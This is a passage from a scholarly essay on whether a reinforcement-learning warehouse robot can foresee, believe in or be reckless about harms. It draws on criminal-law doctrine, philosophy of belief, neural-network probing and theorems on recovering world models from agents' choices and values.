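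But the parent behaves all morning as if the baby were somewhere safe, and is horrified to learn otherwise. By Duff's tests, the parent is plainly unaware. A defender of Husak can reply that people know their own telephone numbers all day without acting on them. But nothing in an ordinary morning calls for a telephone number, whereas knowing about the baby should have stopped the parent from walking away from the car. If that knowledge could not do so without a prompt from somebody else, it was not available in the way that matters. Stark also rejects Husak's equation of awareness with knowledge, arguing that believing a risk exists is enough.

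A policy, too, can retain information without using it. A network might retain information about broken glass from training even though the calculation that selects an aisle doesn't use it. An investigator who found that information in the network would still have to show that it could affect the choice.

### Failing to notice through indifference

Duff's own theory doesn't always require awareness. He holds that recklessness consists in practical indifference to other people's interests, which a person shows through their conduct. Knowingly taking an unreasonable risk shows it most clearly, but failing to notice a risk can show it too. In one of his examples, a bridegroom misses his wedding because he is in the pub and has forgotten about it. Learning that he forgot would not console the bride, since he would have remembered if he had cared about her.

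Duff's legal example is *Miller and Denovan*, a Scottish case in which a robber killed his victim by hitting him on the head with a piece of wood. Duff thinks that even if Miller didn't realise the blow might kill, only someone who cared nothing for the victim's life could have failed to notice. English judges have sometimes reasoned similarly. In *R v Sheppard* (1980), about the wilful neglect of a child, Lord Diplock accepted that a parent could be guilty if he was unaware of a risk to the child's health because he did not care about it. Parker's trial judge spoke of "a man who did not care" whether damage resulted, according to teaching notes from the University of Western Ontario.

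Not every failure to notice shows indifference. Duff discusses Faulkner, a sailor who went to steal rum, lit a match to see by and burned down the ship. The danger was obvious, but it threatened Faulkner too, so it is easier to believe that he was absorbed in the theft than that he didn't care. Duff calls him grossly negligent rather than reckless. He also refuses to call the girl in *Elliott v C* (1983) reckless, because she was of limited intelligence and would not have seen the risk of setting fire to a shed even if she had thought about it.

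Greenberg disputes the theory's claim that an unaware person can have the same kind of fault as a conscious risk-taker. Duff has more recently described recklessness as accepting or endorsing a risk, and Greenberg replies that nobody can accept a risk without being aware of it. He thinks Duff confuses caring too little about someone in general with accepting a particular risk to them. A man's failure to notice his partner's embarrassment may show that he cares too little about her feelings in general, but it doesn't follow that he accepted embarrassing her on this occasion.

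Duff's earlier version, based on indifference, is less vulnerable to that point. Greenberg himself doubts that indifference requires awareness. He objects to this version because, when a life is at stake and the person can pay attention, mere inattention looks just as serious as indifference. Duff can answer that the two have different explanations. A motorist distracted by sudden bad news may care a great deal about pedestrians, but one who knowingly drives at 60 miles an hour down a busy street shows that she doesn't. This seems to be a real difference in character, although juries would often struggle to identify it. In English law since *R v G*, indifference cannot replace awareness of the risk in a charge of criminal damage.

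### Habit and sleepwalking

Before any question of foresight arises, the prosecution must normally show that the defendant acted voluntarily. Lawyers use "automatism" for conduct the mind does not control. The leading case is *Bratty v Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (1961). Hodder Education's *Bratty v Attorney General for Northern Ireland* recounts that Bratty gave a woman a lift and strangled her with her stocking, and said that a "blackness" had come over him. The House of Lords upheld his murder conviction. Lord Denning's definition of an involuntary act in the case has lasted. It covers spasms, reflexes and convulsions, and acts by someone who isn't conscious of what he is doing, such as a sleepwalker.

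Sleepwalkers can do complicated things. In *R v Parks* (1992), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the acquittal of a man who had driven some 20 kilometres to his parents-in-law's house and killed his mother-in-law, apparently while asleep. Skilled performance is therefore not enough to make an act voluntary. (English courts have treated violent sleepwalking as a form of insanity, which leads to a special verdict instead of an ordinary acquittal.)

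A forklift driver's attention may be elsewhere, but she is still in control. She can stop if a colleague shouts, take another aisle if she hears that this one is blocked, and say what she is doing. The Model Penal Code expressly allows habitual movements to count as voluntary. In *Attorney-General's Reference (No 2 of 1992)*, a lorry driver drifted along the hard shoulder of a motorway and hit a stationary van, killing two people. His expert witness described a trance-like state called "driving without awareness", brought on by long, monotonous roads. The Court of Appeal ruled that this was not automatism, because a driver in that state can still steer and automatism requires a total destruction of voluntary control.

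The ruling settled only that the lorry driver was driving. He may not have known the van was there. Crosby observes that experience can make a person's responses automatic and reduce their awareness of what is going on, while a novice may take more care. A person acting from habit may still move in ways that reflect their knowledge of a danger, or may have stopped using that knowledge. The fact that the driver acted voluntarily doesn't show which was true of him.

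### Requirements for a learned policy

On the latent view, when the robot chooses an aisle, it must carry the information that driving on will crush the crate, or may injure a worker, in a form that could guide its choice. It need not put this information into words or act differently because of it. The forklift driver knows about the glass and drives on anyway, but she could use what she knows. If she learned that the crate held her own belongings, she would take the long aisle without first having to discover that trucks crush crates. The table with entries of 8 and 5 contains no information that could be used this way. A neural network might, and finding out whether one does requires experiments.

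The occurrent view also requires conscious thought at the moment of choice. An active internal prediction of broken glass would meet the timing requirement, but finding one would not show that the robot was conscious of anything. A policy could meet every requirement of the latent view without our knowing whether the robot was conscious of anything.

Duff's theory may allow a court to find recklessness without foresight, but only in an agent capable of caring. The bridegroom's forgetfulness counts against him because he was capable of caring, and if he had cared, he would have remembered. The robot's reward has no term for the worker, so it chooses an aisle without taking her safety into account. This lack of concern is not enough to make the robot reckless, since a runaway trolley also lacks concern and people don't call it reckless.

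## What it takes to hold a belief about an outcome

Foreseeing a result involves believing that it will, or at least may, happen. A runaway trolley has no beliefs, so it cannot foresee that it will hit anyone. Belief is also part of intention, on the definition that Ashton and Franklin take from Duff. An agent acts with the intention of bringing about a result if it wants the result, believes that its action might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. They point out that this definition does not require the agent to plan. A model-free policy might therefore satisfy it, provided that the policy can have the belief.

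Philosophers disagree about what having a belief involves, and two versions of the warehouse robot help to show where the disagreement matters. The table robot stores an action for each picture its camera can deliver and carries out the one listed. The forecasting robot has an explicit world model that tracks the crate, so before it chooses an aisle, it works out the results of taking each one, including the damage to the glass. In ordinary use, both robots take the short aisle and crush the crate, so nobody watching could tell them apart.

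### Stored representations

In *Methodological Solipsism Considered as a Research Strategy in Cognitive Psychology* (1980), Jerry Fodor described a theory on which beliefs and desires "are relations that organisms bear to mental representations". On this view, someone who believes that the glass will break has something in her head that means *the glass will break*, much as a sentence does. It plays a part in her reasoning and might, for example, lead to another representation, of the apology she will owe the customer.

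Fodor's theory uses the computer to explain how a belief can be true or false and also cause behaviour. Most physical causes, such as a push, are neither true nor false. A computer operates only on the physical form of its symbols, but engineers can design the operations so that true symbols lead to further true ones.

Daniel Dennett objected with the example of a chess program. A programmer had remarked that a rival's program thought it should get its queen out early. The remark helps people predict the program's play, but nothing written in the program has that meaning. Fodor replied in "The Persistence of the Attitudes" (1987), which José Luis Bermúdez includes in *Philosophy of Psychology* (2006). Fodor distinguished the rules a system follows from the information it works on. Designers can build rules into the hardware, and they must build in some of them, because a computer whose rules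 were all merely written down would be as inert as a blackboard. But if a thought is a step in a process, Fodor insists that the system must explicitly represent what the thought is about. The chess program must represent board positions, since it computes with them.

The forecasting robot meets this requirement, because its estimate for the crate is a step in its calculation. The table robot goes straight from a picture to an action, so on Fodor's view it has no belief about what will happen to the glass. To establish that a trained neural network has such a belief, an investigator would have to find an internal state that represents the coming damage, then show that later steps depend on it.

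Fodor also allowed for beliefs that a person isn't currently using, which he treated as dispositions to form the representation. But he held that a mere disposition causes nothing. If the forklift driver slows down near the side door without thinking about it, on his view some representation of the danger must be active at the time, whether or not she is conscious of it.

### Functions acquired through learning

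Fodor's requirement leaves open why a pattern inside a machine should mean *crate* and not, say, *large brown object*. Fred Dretske argued in *Explaining Behavior* (1988) that learning can settle what an internal state means. Some internal states vary reliably with outside conditions, as a fuel gauge's needle varies with the level in the tank. Suppose a bird has a state that occurs when it sees a certain poisonous butterfly, and the bird gets sick from eating one. Learning then connects the state to avoidance because the state indicates the poisonous butterfly. From then on, according to Dretske, the state has the function of indicating that butterfly. The bird is therefore mistaken if a harmless lookalike triggers the state, which it couldn't be if the state merely correlated with things.

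Dretske was trying to show that meaning helps explain behavior. In a 1990 passage that *It Is What You Think* quotes, he described the prevailing view among materialists that even if some internal events have meanings, the meanings don't help explain what those events cause. In the bird's case the meaning does help, since the connection that now makes the bird turn away exists because of what the state indicated while the bird was learning.

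Reinforcement learning strengthens connections in much the same way, so a model-free policy can have beliefs on Dretske's view. A network that learned to stop at walls may well believe that there is a wall ahead. Even the table robot might have beliefs about where it is, if it filled in its table by trial and error. Beliefs about the glass are harder to acquire. Part of a network may respond to crates, but breaking glass doesn't reduce the robot's reward, so the damage would not lead training to connect that part to the steering. A penalty for breakages could create the connection, but the state would then indicate a crate that is already there, and foresight requires a state about what will happen to the crate.

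The forecasting robot has a state about the crate's future, because engineers trained its model by comparing predictions with what the camera later showed. It is debatable whether Dretske would count this state as a belief. He required a belief to have come to influence behaviour because of what it indicates, and the forecast of broken glass has never affected which aisle the robot takes.

Many philosophers dislike the idea that a belief depends on the past. If lightning struck a heap of scrap and produced an exact copy of the trained robot, the copy would do everything the original does but, on Dretske's account, believe nothing. Dretske accepted that conclusion. A more practical worry is that if a company copied one trained network into a thousand robots, the account might deny them beliefs because none of them learned anything itself. His defenders have a good answer, which is that the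 connections in every copy exist because of what happened in training. To apply his account, an investigator would need the training history and experiments showing which conditions in training produced which connections.

### Dispositions

In "A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief" (2002), Eric Schwitzgebel argued that to believe something is to match, closely enough, the pattern of dispositions that people associate with believing it. These include dispositions to act, such as avoiding the crate if the glass is one's own, to feel, such as being surprised if the crate survives, and to think, such as concluding that somebody will have to sweep up. His account doesn't depend on what a believer stores or how it got there. Stark's account of awareness in criminal law is also dispositional.

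Schwitzgebel's view works well for people who match only part of the pattern. He describes a man who learns that a bridge on his way to work has closed, and would say so if asked, but still sets off towards it out of habit. Schwitzgebel thinks that once someone has listed what the man is disposed to do, think and feel, there is no further fact about whether he believes the bridge is closed. If beliefs are instead stored representations, it seems that he must either have the belief or lack it.

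An older version of the view, behaviourism, defined mental states by behaviour alone, and most philosophers think it failed. Ned Block gives one reason in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Someone who wants an ice cream will take one that is in front of him only if he knows what it is and doesn't mind owing a favour. What a desire leads to therefore depends on the person's other mental states, and the same is true of a belief. Another problem is that a good actor can behave exactly like someone in pain without being in pain. Schwitzgebel can answer both objections because his account of belief can refer to other mental states. It can include their effects on behaviour, and someone who only pretends to believe something will lack the feelings and private conclusions that go with the belief.

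Dispositions include what a robot would do in situations that never arise, and the two robots differ in these. Suppose the warehouse manager starts deducting 4 points for each broken crate. The forecasting robot recalculates the short aisle as 8 − 0.99 × 4 = 4.04, which is less than the long aisle's 5, and takes the long aisle on its next trip. The table robot keeps crushing crates until further training changes its entries. The forecasting robot therefore has more of the dispositions that go with believing that the glass will break, though perhaps none of the feelings. Schwitzgebel can say that it falls somewhere between believing and not believing. An investigator would have to test a trained policy in many unusual situations to place it on that scale.

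### Prediction from outside

Dennett (1981) argues in *True Believers* that any system whose behaviour can be predicted reliably and in quantity from the intentional stance is a believer. An observer taking this stance treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. On his account, the system believes whatever the most predictive interpretation attributes to it.

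Dennett imagines Martians who know enough physics to predict human movements particle by particle. A Martian and a human overhear Mrs Gardner on the phone with someone who is coming home within the hour, bringing the boss to dinner and picking up wine on the way. The human predicts that a car will arrive with two people and a bottle of wine. The Martian can make the same prediction only by calculating every turn and near-collision along the route, and cannot understand how the human managed without those calculations. Dennett concludes that behaviour contains real patterns that an observer can see only by thinking in terms of beliefs and desires.

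Dennett's account can look too generous, because an observer could correctly predict a lectern's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent that believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. Dennett replies that the observer gains nothing, since everyone already knew the lectern would stay put. He grants a thermostat a few belief-like states, but they are so unspecific that the same device could regulate the water in a tank. As designers add senses and abilities, each internal state suits fewer surroundings, until it is reasonable to say the device has beliefs about heat and about this particular room. Jonathan Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* discusses a further "unity condition". An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many sensory inputs, and a single mechanical explanation is unlikely to cover them all. Describing what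 the animal wants and thinks therefore reveals something that the mechanical facts would not. A simple thermostat, by contrast, has one mechanism that explains everything it does.

Dennett's approach has trouble with side effects that a system doesn't care about. An observer can predict both robots by supposing that they want to deliver parcels quickly and believe that the short aisle is faster. Adding a belief about the glass doesn't improve these predictions. Dennett's own rule is to attribute the truths that a system's experience has made available and that are relevant to its interests, and broken glass is irrelevant to a robot whose reward ignores it. Yet people foresee plenty of side effects that they don't care about, and the doctrine of oblique intent exists to deal with them. Useful evidence would come from situations in which the glass does matter to the robot. Once the manager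 introduces the charge, an observer who attributes the belief to both robots will expect both to take the detour on the next trip, but only the forecasting robot will do so.

### Block's lookup table

The manager's charge distinguishes the robots only because the table is small. Suppose programmers extend the table to cover every sequence of pictures and signals the robot could receive in its working life, including any announcement about glass, and set each entry to what the forecasting robot would do. The two robots would then behave alike in every possible situation.

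Block imagined a machine of this kind to show that behaviour cannot settle whether something is intelligent. It holds typed conversations lasting up to an hour. Programmers first list every conversation of that length in which one party's replies are sensible. When somebody types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. It can respond sensibly to anything, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking in advance. He extends the argument to robots by imagining one whose eyes deliver pictures made of black and white dots. Only a finite number of such pictures can arrive in a limited time, so in principle programmers could list every possible sequence.

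Block was writing about intelligence, but the accounts of belief also disagree about his example. Fodor would deny that the extended table robot believes the glass will break, because nothing in the table stands for broken glass. Dretske would also deny it, because programmers filled in the table and the robot learned nothing. Dennett's criterion, taken literally, counts the robot as a believer just as much as the forecasting robot. On Schwitzgebel's view, it has all the outward dispositions, but it draws no conclusions and presumably feels nothing. If a robot had somehow filled in the whole table by its own trial and error, its choices would no longer come from its programmers, but it would still choose an aisle without predicting anything.

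In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, Hanoch Ben-Yami rejects Block's diagnosis and argues that the machine's fault is in its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. A behavioural test may therefore still work for conversation, but it is harder to see what fault in behaviour could disqualify a robot that never speaks and always drives as the forecasting robot would.

Nobody could build such a table. Block considers an estimate that an hour's conversation would require about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings of sentences, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, so one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute it.

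As with backgammon positions, there are far too many possible camera pictures for an actual machine's policy to look each one up. Dennett similarly argues that brains must represent things efficiently, because the possibilities multiply too fast for any other method. A court can therefore treat success in varied tests as good evidence against a pure lookup table. Such success is weaker evidence of foresight, because a network can also handle many pictures by treating similar ones alike, without representing what will happen next.

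### Surprise and the concept of belief

In an essay first published in 1982 and reprinted in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective* (2001), Donald Davidson sets a much higher standard. He discusses Norman Malcolm's example of a dog that chases a cat towards an oak, doesn't see it swerve up a nearby maple, and barks up the oak. Malcolm thought we could say that the dog believes the cat went up the oak. Davidson points out that the oak is also the oldest tree in sight, and that a person could believe the cat went up the oak without believing it went up the oldest tree. He sees no way to tell which of these the dog believes. He also doubts that the dog has any beliefs about trees as such, because those would depend on many other beliefs, such as that trees grow and need water.

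Davidson then argues that a believer must be capable of surprise. If he believes there is a coin in his pocket and finds the pocket empty, he is surprised and not merely startled, because he realises his earlier belief was false. That realisation is a belief about a belief. He concludes that a creature can have beliefs only if it has the concept of belief, and with it the idea that reality may differ from what one thinks. He thinks a creature gets this idea by using language to communicate with others about a shared world, although he admits he cannot prove there is no other way.

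Davidson's standard for belief seems to rule out too much, since people successfully predict what dogs do by attributing beliefs to them. Davidson replies that such an explanation can be useful without being true. Someone might explain the path of a heat-seeking missile by saying that it wants to destroy an aeroplane, but anyone who knows that people designed it to do that has a better explanation. Adina Roskies, discussing *Davidson's Master Argument*, doubts that interpreting others requires a robust concept of belief when a weaker one might do. An animal could perhaps notice that things had turned out differently from what it expected without having any general idea of truth.

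Neither robot has beliefs by Davidson's full standard, and no experiment on how they choose an aisle could change that. Only the forecasting robot meets a weaker requirement, that it register when a prediction fails. When the crate survives, the robot can compare its prediction with the camera picture and detect the mismatch. The error in Q-learning concerns only reward, so a Q-learning robot with accurate entries registers nothing unusual. Courts have had little reason to choose between the two requirements, because ordinary human defendants meet both.

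### Values and beliefs

Many model-free policies store values as well as actions. The Q-learning robot's entry of 8 for the short aisle, for example, resembles a belief in that it can be wrong and experience corrects it, but the belief would be only about reward.

Suppose the Q-learning robot trains under the manager's charge. After enough broken crates, its entry for the short aisle settles at about 4.04 and it switches to the long aisle. The entry would settle at the same value if the short aisle had no crate in it and took 59.6 seconds, so this value doesn't show that the robot has learned that the glass breaks. The number combines how likely each event is with how much it matters, and nobody can recover the two from the number alone. Mathematicians have proved more generally that values do not always determine outcomes.

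People can also value something without having the corresponding belief. The psychologist Martin Seligman once ate a steak with béarnaise sauce and came down with stomach flu that night. Afterwards he couldn't bear the sauce, although he knew it hadn't made him ill. The experience lowered the sauce's value for him without leading him to believe it would make him sick.

What a stored value represents depends on the signal it was trained to predict, so a number learned by trial and error can still be a forecast of an event. If engineers trained a second table with a "reward" of 1 whenever the glass breaks and 0 otherwise, the entry for the short aisle would approach 0.99, the probability of breakage. In 2011, Richard Sutton and colleagues described a robot that learned many similar predictions in parallel about its own sensor readings.

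### Information that an observer can extract

Researchers often study what a network represents by training a probe, a simple classifier that reads a particular fact from the network's internal activations. Suppose a probe on the robot's network detects with 99% accuracy that glass is about to break. The network itself may still predict nothing. The robot's camera shows the crate, and a robot that turns into the short aisle crushes it on 99% of trips, so a probe can be right 99% of the time by detecting only that the crate is ahead and the robot is turning in. The probe may have learned the link between turning in and broken glass entirely from its own training examples. Similarly, botanists can work out a tree's age from its rings even though the tree has no belief about its age.

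Li and colleagues propose conditions that exclude the most trivial probing results. The probe has to be simple, usually no more than a weighted sum of the activations, because a complicated probe could compute the information itself. A similarly simple probe must also fail when researchers apply it directly to the network's input, because otherwise the network may only be passing on information the input already contained. This second condition excludes more than one might expect, since even plain counts of which words occur near each other contain a rough linear model of some geographical and social facts. Researchers can then use interventions to check whether the information affects what the network does.

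These conditions don't depend on language. The paper opens with a hypothetical robot vacuum cleaner whose network works out where the robot is on a floor plan and uses that to control the motors. Li and colleagues also say that a program that perfectly predicts the next noughts and crosses board by looking up sequences of moves does not have a model of the game. But their conditions concern only the present state of the world, so a network could meet them all without foreseeing anything.

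A network trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews turned out to contain a single neuron that was extremely good at indicating whether a review was positive or negative, although nobody had trained it to detect this. Later work questioned how much this neuron contributes to the network's predictions. That doubt matters on Fodor's view, because a representation can count as a belief only if it is a step in the system's processing.

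Information can affect behaviour without being a belief. Fodor accepted that the nervous system uses many representations, for example in tying a shoelace, that common sense would not count as the person's beliefs. Stephen Stich's "Beliefs and Subdoxastic States" (1978) gives the example of an experiment in which men found photographs of women's faces more attractive when the pupils were larger, without realising that pupil size had influenced them. The men could not use the information about pupil size in the rest of their thinking, and Stich argued that states this isolated are not beliefs.

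A robot's network could contain something similar. One part might detect an imminent collision with the crate and brace the motors, but have no connection to the part that chooses the aisle. An investigator could alter the first part's state and watch the motors respond, which would show that the robot represents a coming jolt. To show that the robot believes the glass will break, in a way that could have guided its choice of aisle, she would have to find that it uses this information at the junction once the glass began to matter.

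## Mathematical proofs about what a policy or its values reveal of the world

Mathematicians have proved, for several kinds of agent, how much anyone could work out about the agent's world from its choices or stored values alone, without examining its network. The answer depends mostly on how many different goals the agent has learned to pursue. If a warehouse robot is good at many goals, its policy may be enough to work out the warehouse's transition function almost completely. The values of a robot that has learned only one goal may be consistent with very different worlds.

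### Values that fit more than one world

Suppose the warehouse manager deducts 1 point for a crushed crate and 990 points for an injured worker, and the robot learns a value of 7.01 for the short aisle. That value is correct if the robot crushes the crate on 99% of trips and the side door stays locked, because 8 − 0.99 × 1 = 7.01. It is also correct if nobody leaves crates in the aisle and the robot hits a worker on 0.1% of trips, because 8 − 0.001 × 990 = 7.01.

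A human driver who knew the warehouse with the crate would foresee property damage as a virtual certainty, while one who knew the warehouse with the open door would be aware of a small risk to a person. The law has different tests for these two states of mind. But the robot's value is 7.01 in both warehouses, and it makes the same choice in both because 7.01 is higher than the long aisle's 5.

Different transition functions can produce exactly the same values, which researchers call *value equivalence*. Knowing the penalties doesn't help, because they are the same in both warehouses. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that involves no chance. In a maze where only the exit earns a reward, the value of a position depends only on its distance from the exit. An investigator can calculate from the value of a move how many steps will remain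 afterwards, but if several squares are that far from the exit, she can't tell which of them the move leads to.

### Two older theorems

The statistician Leonard Savage proved in the 1950s that if a person's preferences among uncertain options are consistent in certain ways, the person acts as if maximising expected benefit according to some set of probabilities. An investigator could therefore attribute beliefs to an agent from its preferences. Richens and colleagues object that those beliefs need have nothing to do with how the world works, so older results like this one do not establish that any capable agent must have a model of its surroundings. It may even be possible to fit beliefs and desires to an agent that picks its actions at random. Savage's theorem also assumes a complete ranking of the options, whereas a policy shows only which option comes top.

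According to Richens and colleagues, the "good regulator" theorem, which Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published in 1970, proves much less than its slogan that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. It shows that, under strong assumptions, an agent that keeps its surroundings as orderly as possible must respond to each state in one fixed way, and the theorem's interpreters call that set of responses a model. By that definition, the responses of a robot that took the short aisle whatever its camera showed would count as a model. To show that a robot has learned something true about the aisle, a proof has to start from what the robot can achieve.

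### Recovering probabilities from choices

Richens and colleagues consider a *goal-conditioned* agent, which chooses actions based on the current state and a goal it is given. A goal is a situation to bring about now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can be combined into a sequence, whose *depth* is the number of goals it contains. A goal can also offer alternatives. In one of their examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a fixed series of operations or find an engineer and report the fault. The better option depends on how hard the repair is and how easy engineers are to find, so we can infer something about both from a competent robot's choice.

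The theorem allows for an imperfect agent. The agent's *failure rate*, δ, is the largest fraction by which its chance of achieving a goal can fall short of the best possible agent's. If δ is 0.2 and the best possible agent would achieve some goal half the time, this agent must achieve it at least 40% of the time. The theorem assumes that this limit holds for every goal up to some depth n, although the proof uses only a small selection of them. The environment must have a finite number of states, fixed transition probabilities, and some route from every state to every other. The agent must see the whole state and not choose at random.

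Suppose an investigator wants to know how likely such a robot is to crush the crate when it turns into the short aisle. She gives it a goal with two options. It can flash a green light, make 50 trips into the aisle and crush the crate on *at most* k of them, or it can flash a red light, make the same 50 trips and crush the crate on *more than* k. Staff put out a new crate each time. The robot can't control how many crates break once it is making the trips, so its best choice is to pick the more likely option at the start. The investigator only needs to see the colour of the light, and can then stop the robot and repeat the test with a different k.

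As k rises from 0 to 50, a perfect robot switches from red to green when k reaches the median number of breakages. The investigator divides that k by 50 to get her estimate. If the true probability is 0.99, the robot will crush all 50 crates about 60% of the time. It therefore flashes red at k = 49, betting that it will crush all 50, and green at k = 50, because it can't crush more than 50. Her estimate is 50/50 = 1, which is 0.01 too high.

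The goal in this example has a depth of 101, made up of two parts for each trip (getting into position and turning in, then the result) and one for the light. Theorem 1 of the paper limits the error of such estimates for any agent that meets the conditions:

|estimate − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Here P is the true probability of the transition. The limit tightens as the agent handles deeper goals or fails less often. If an agent can handle deep enough goals, its policy must encode an accurate model even if its failure rate is high.

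### Near-certain results and small risks

For a perfect agent at depth 101, the denominator is 100. When P is 0.99, the error is at most √(0.0198/100), or about 0.014. The investigator might therefore get an answer as low as 0.976, which is still close to certain.

For the worker, P is 0.001 and the same formula gives an error of up to about 0.0045, which is smaller in absolute terms but four and a half times the risk itself. In practice the estimate will be zero, because a perfect robot flashes green at k = 0 whenever 50 trips are more likely than not to pass without an injury. This is true of any risk below about 1.4% per trip, so the robot's lights would be the same whether the chance of hitting someone was one in a thousand, one in a million or zero.

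By the formula, estimating the risk to the worker to within half its size requires a depth of about 8,000, or about 4,000 trips. If the agent is guaranteed to succeed only half as often as the best possible agent (δ = 0.5), the required depth doubles. Richens and colleagues also derive a sharper limit for nearly perfect agents, but it applies only when there are enough trips for the event to happen many times, which for a risk this small again means thousands of trips.

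The theorem therefore gives much better support to a finding that an agent encodes near-certain results than to a finding that it encodes small risks. Oblique intent concerns near-certain results. Recklessness, for which English law sets no minimum probability, often concerns small risks. The formula also does not depend on how serious the harm is, so the theorem does not require an agent to learn the risk of a rare death any better than that of an equally rare scratch. A human driver, by contrast, might remember a one-in-a-thousand danger because it could kill somebody.

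An agent may learn more than the theorem requires. The formula limits how wrong the investigator's estimate can be, but an estimate of zero is no evidence that the robot's network lacks information about the side door.

### Agents with only immediate goals

The formula is useless at a depth of one, and Richens and colleagues prove in their Theorem 2 that no other method would work either. If an agent is perfect at bringing about a situation with its next action but has no other competence, nothing about the individual transition probabilities can be recovered from its policy.

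This is because such an agent needs to know only which action gives the best chance of success, not how large that chance is. If someone tells the robot to break glass immediately and it turns into the short aisle, an observer can infer that this aisle is at least as likely to produce broken glass as the other. The chances could be 99% and zero, or 0.1% and zero. They could also be equal, in which case either choice is optimal. The proof uses this last possibility. Whatever the agent chooses, its choices are consistent with a world in which all actions have the same effects, and those effects can have any probabilities.

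An agent with immediate goals may still have a model, but its success is not evidence of one, because it can perform perfectly without a model.

### A test in a small world

To test the extraction, Richens and colleagues built a random artificial world with 20 states and five actions, in which each action could lead to at most five different states. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 random steps, then used a simpler version of the either-or questions. With questions up to depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps and 0.034 for those trained on 10,000. For the better-trained agents, increasing the depth from 10 to 100 cut the error from 0.066 to 0.032, but going on to depth 600 barely reduced it further.

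Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's condition of a limited failure rate on all of them. The extraction still worked, which suggests that good average performance can be enough. But these agents were model-based. Each used an explicit world model to choose, although the extraction procedure used only the choices. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover a world model the agent already has, but not that model-free training produces one. In this paper, only the theorem supports that conclusion.

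### Random choices and hidden states

Many trained policies choose partly at random, and few robots see everything relevant around them. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to cover both cases. For agents that act randomly, the theorem requires a failure rate below one half. Otherwise an agent could choose between the green and red lights by tossing a coin and succeed at least half as often as the best possible agent, though its choices would reveal nothing about the world.

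The limit on the error is also looser. With 50 trips and a failure rate of zero, it is about 0.046 for the crate and 0.035 for the worker. The investigator could still tell that the glass was very likely to break, but her error about the worker could be as much as 35 times the risk.

Cifuentes also shows that much simpler questions are enough. The investigator can offer a choice between just two fixed sequences, such as hitting a worker on a single trip or making m trips in a row without hitting anyone. For non-random agents, the investigator's error then shrinks faster with goal depth than Theorem 1 guarantees. But small risks remain hard to detect. If the true risk is one in a thousand per trip, a perfect robot will choose the safe trips until m reaches about 6,900, when hitting a worker on a single trip becomes more likely than making all m trips safely.

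Cifuentes points out that, oddly, the extension to hidden states allows a robot with no working sensors, to which every state looks the same, to be a perfect agent in the theorem's sense. The robot can flash the right light and then move about at random until it has made enough trips, because the goal doesn't penalise delay. Its first choice depends on the true probability of a breakage, so an investigator can recover that probability, yet the robot could achieve the goal without ever registering it. The result holds because the goals refer to what really happens. If they referred only to what the robot observes, a robot with no sensors could be perfect while encoding nothing about the aisle.

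This is closer to ordinary foresight than it sounds. A driver can know that one trip in a thousand ends in an injury even if she can never see behind the side door. Recklessness depends on her awareness of that risk, not on whether she notices the impact afterwards.

Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt had proved a related theorem in 2024, about agents that adapt to changes in their surroundings instead of taking on new goals. An agent that copes with a wide enough range of changes must have learned a *causal* model. Richens and colleagues explain that adapting to such changes requires more knowledge than pursuing many goals in an unchanging world. Suppose a crushed crate and a ringing alarm always appear in the same time step. The transition function gives the probability that both occur, but it doesn't specify whether the crushing set off the alarm. A robot can do without that information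 in an unchanged warehouse, but needs it to cope after an engineer rewires the alarm.

### Recovering a model from values

Letcher and colleagues start from stored values instead of choices, which brings them closer to the Q-learning robot. Q-learning treats the world as fixed and adjusts the values until they fit it. Their method, *P-learning*, does the reverse: it treats the values as fixed and adjusts a candidate transition function until the two agree. Agreement means satisfying the Bellman equation, which relates the value of an action to the states it may lead to:

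Q(s, a) = sum over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × ( r(s′) + γV(s′) )

The investigator knows the reward r, the discount factor γ, and the values Q and V, where V(s′) is the value of continuing from the next state s′ under the agent's policy. Only the probabilities of reaching each next state are unknown. One reward gives one equation for each state and action, which is usually fewer equations than unknowns.

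In the 7.01 example, the chance of breaking glass plus 990 times the chance of hitting a worker must equal 0.99. Many pairs of probabilities satisfy this equation, but both probabilities can be determined if the robot has also learned values for a second reward, which deducts a point only for broken glass. If the short aisle is worth 7.01 under this reward too, the chance of breaking glass must be 0.99 and the chance of hitting a worker must be zero. If it is worth 8, the glass never breaks and the chance of hitting a worker is 0.001.

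Letcher and colleagues prove that, in a world with chance events, as many rewards as there are states are enough for almost any choice of rewards, meaning that rewards picked at random will work with probability one. Fewer are enough if each action can lead to only a few states. If there are at most N possible next states, N − 1 rewards are enough when the investigator knows which states they are, and 2N − 1 are enough when she doesn't.

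If chance plays no part, each action leads to one state, and a single reward is nearly always enough to identify it. Under almost any reward, no two states are worth the same, so the investigator only has to find the state whose worth matches the action's value. The original warehouse reward is an exception. The midpoint of the aisle is worth 9 whatever has happened to the crate, so she couldn't tell from the robot's values that it broke the glass, even if it did so on every trip.

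Letcher and colleagues suggest fixing this by adding a little random noise to the reward for each state. If arriving at the midpoint with the crate intact earned an extra 0.001, the two situations would have different values. But no method is reliable once errors in the values reach half the gap between two states, which here is 0.0005, and it is hard to train a neural network to that precision.

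When outcomes depend on chance, values for a single reward can fail to show how the world works. Suppose a trip can end with no broken crates, one or two, worth 8, 7 and 6 points respectively. A trip that always breaks one crate has the same average reward as a trip that is equally likely to break none or two, even though damage is certain on the first and has only an even chance on the second. Letcher and colleagues build on this kind of trade-off to prove that in some worlds with four or more states, no single reward is enough to tell which of several transition functions is the true one, even if an investigator has the exact values for every possible policy and every discount factor.

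### A robot arm with four targets

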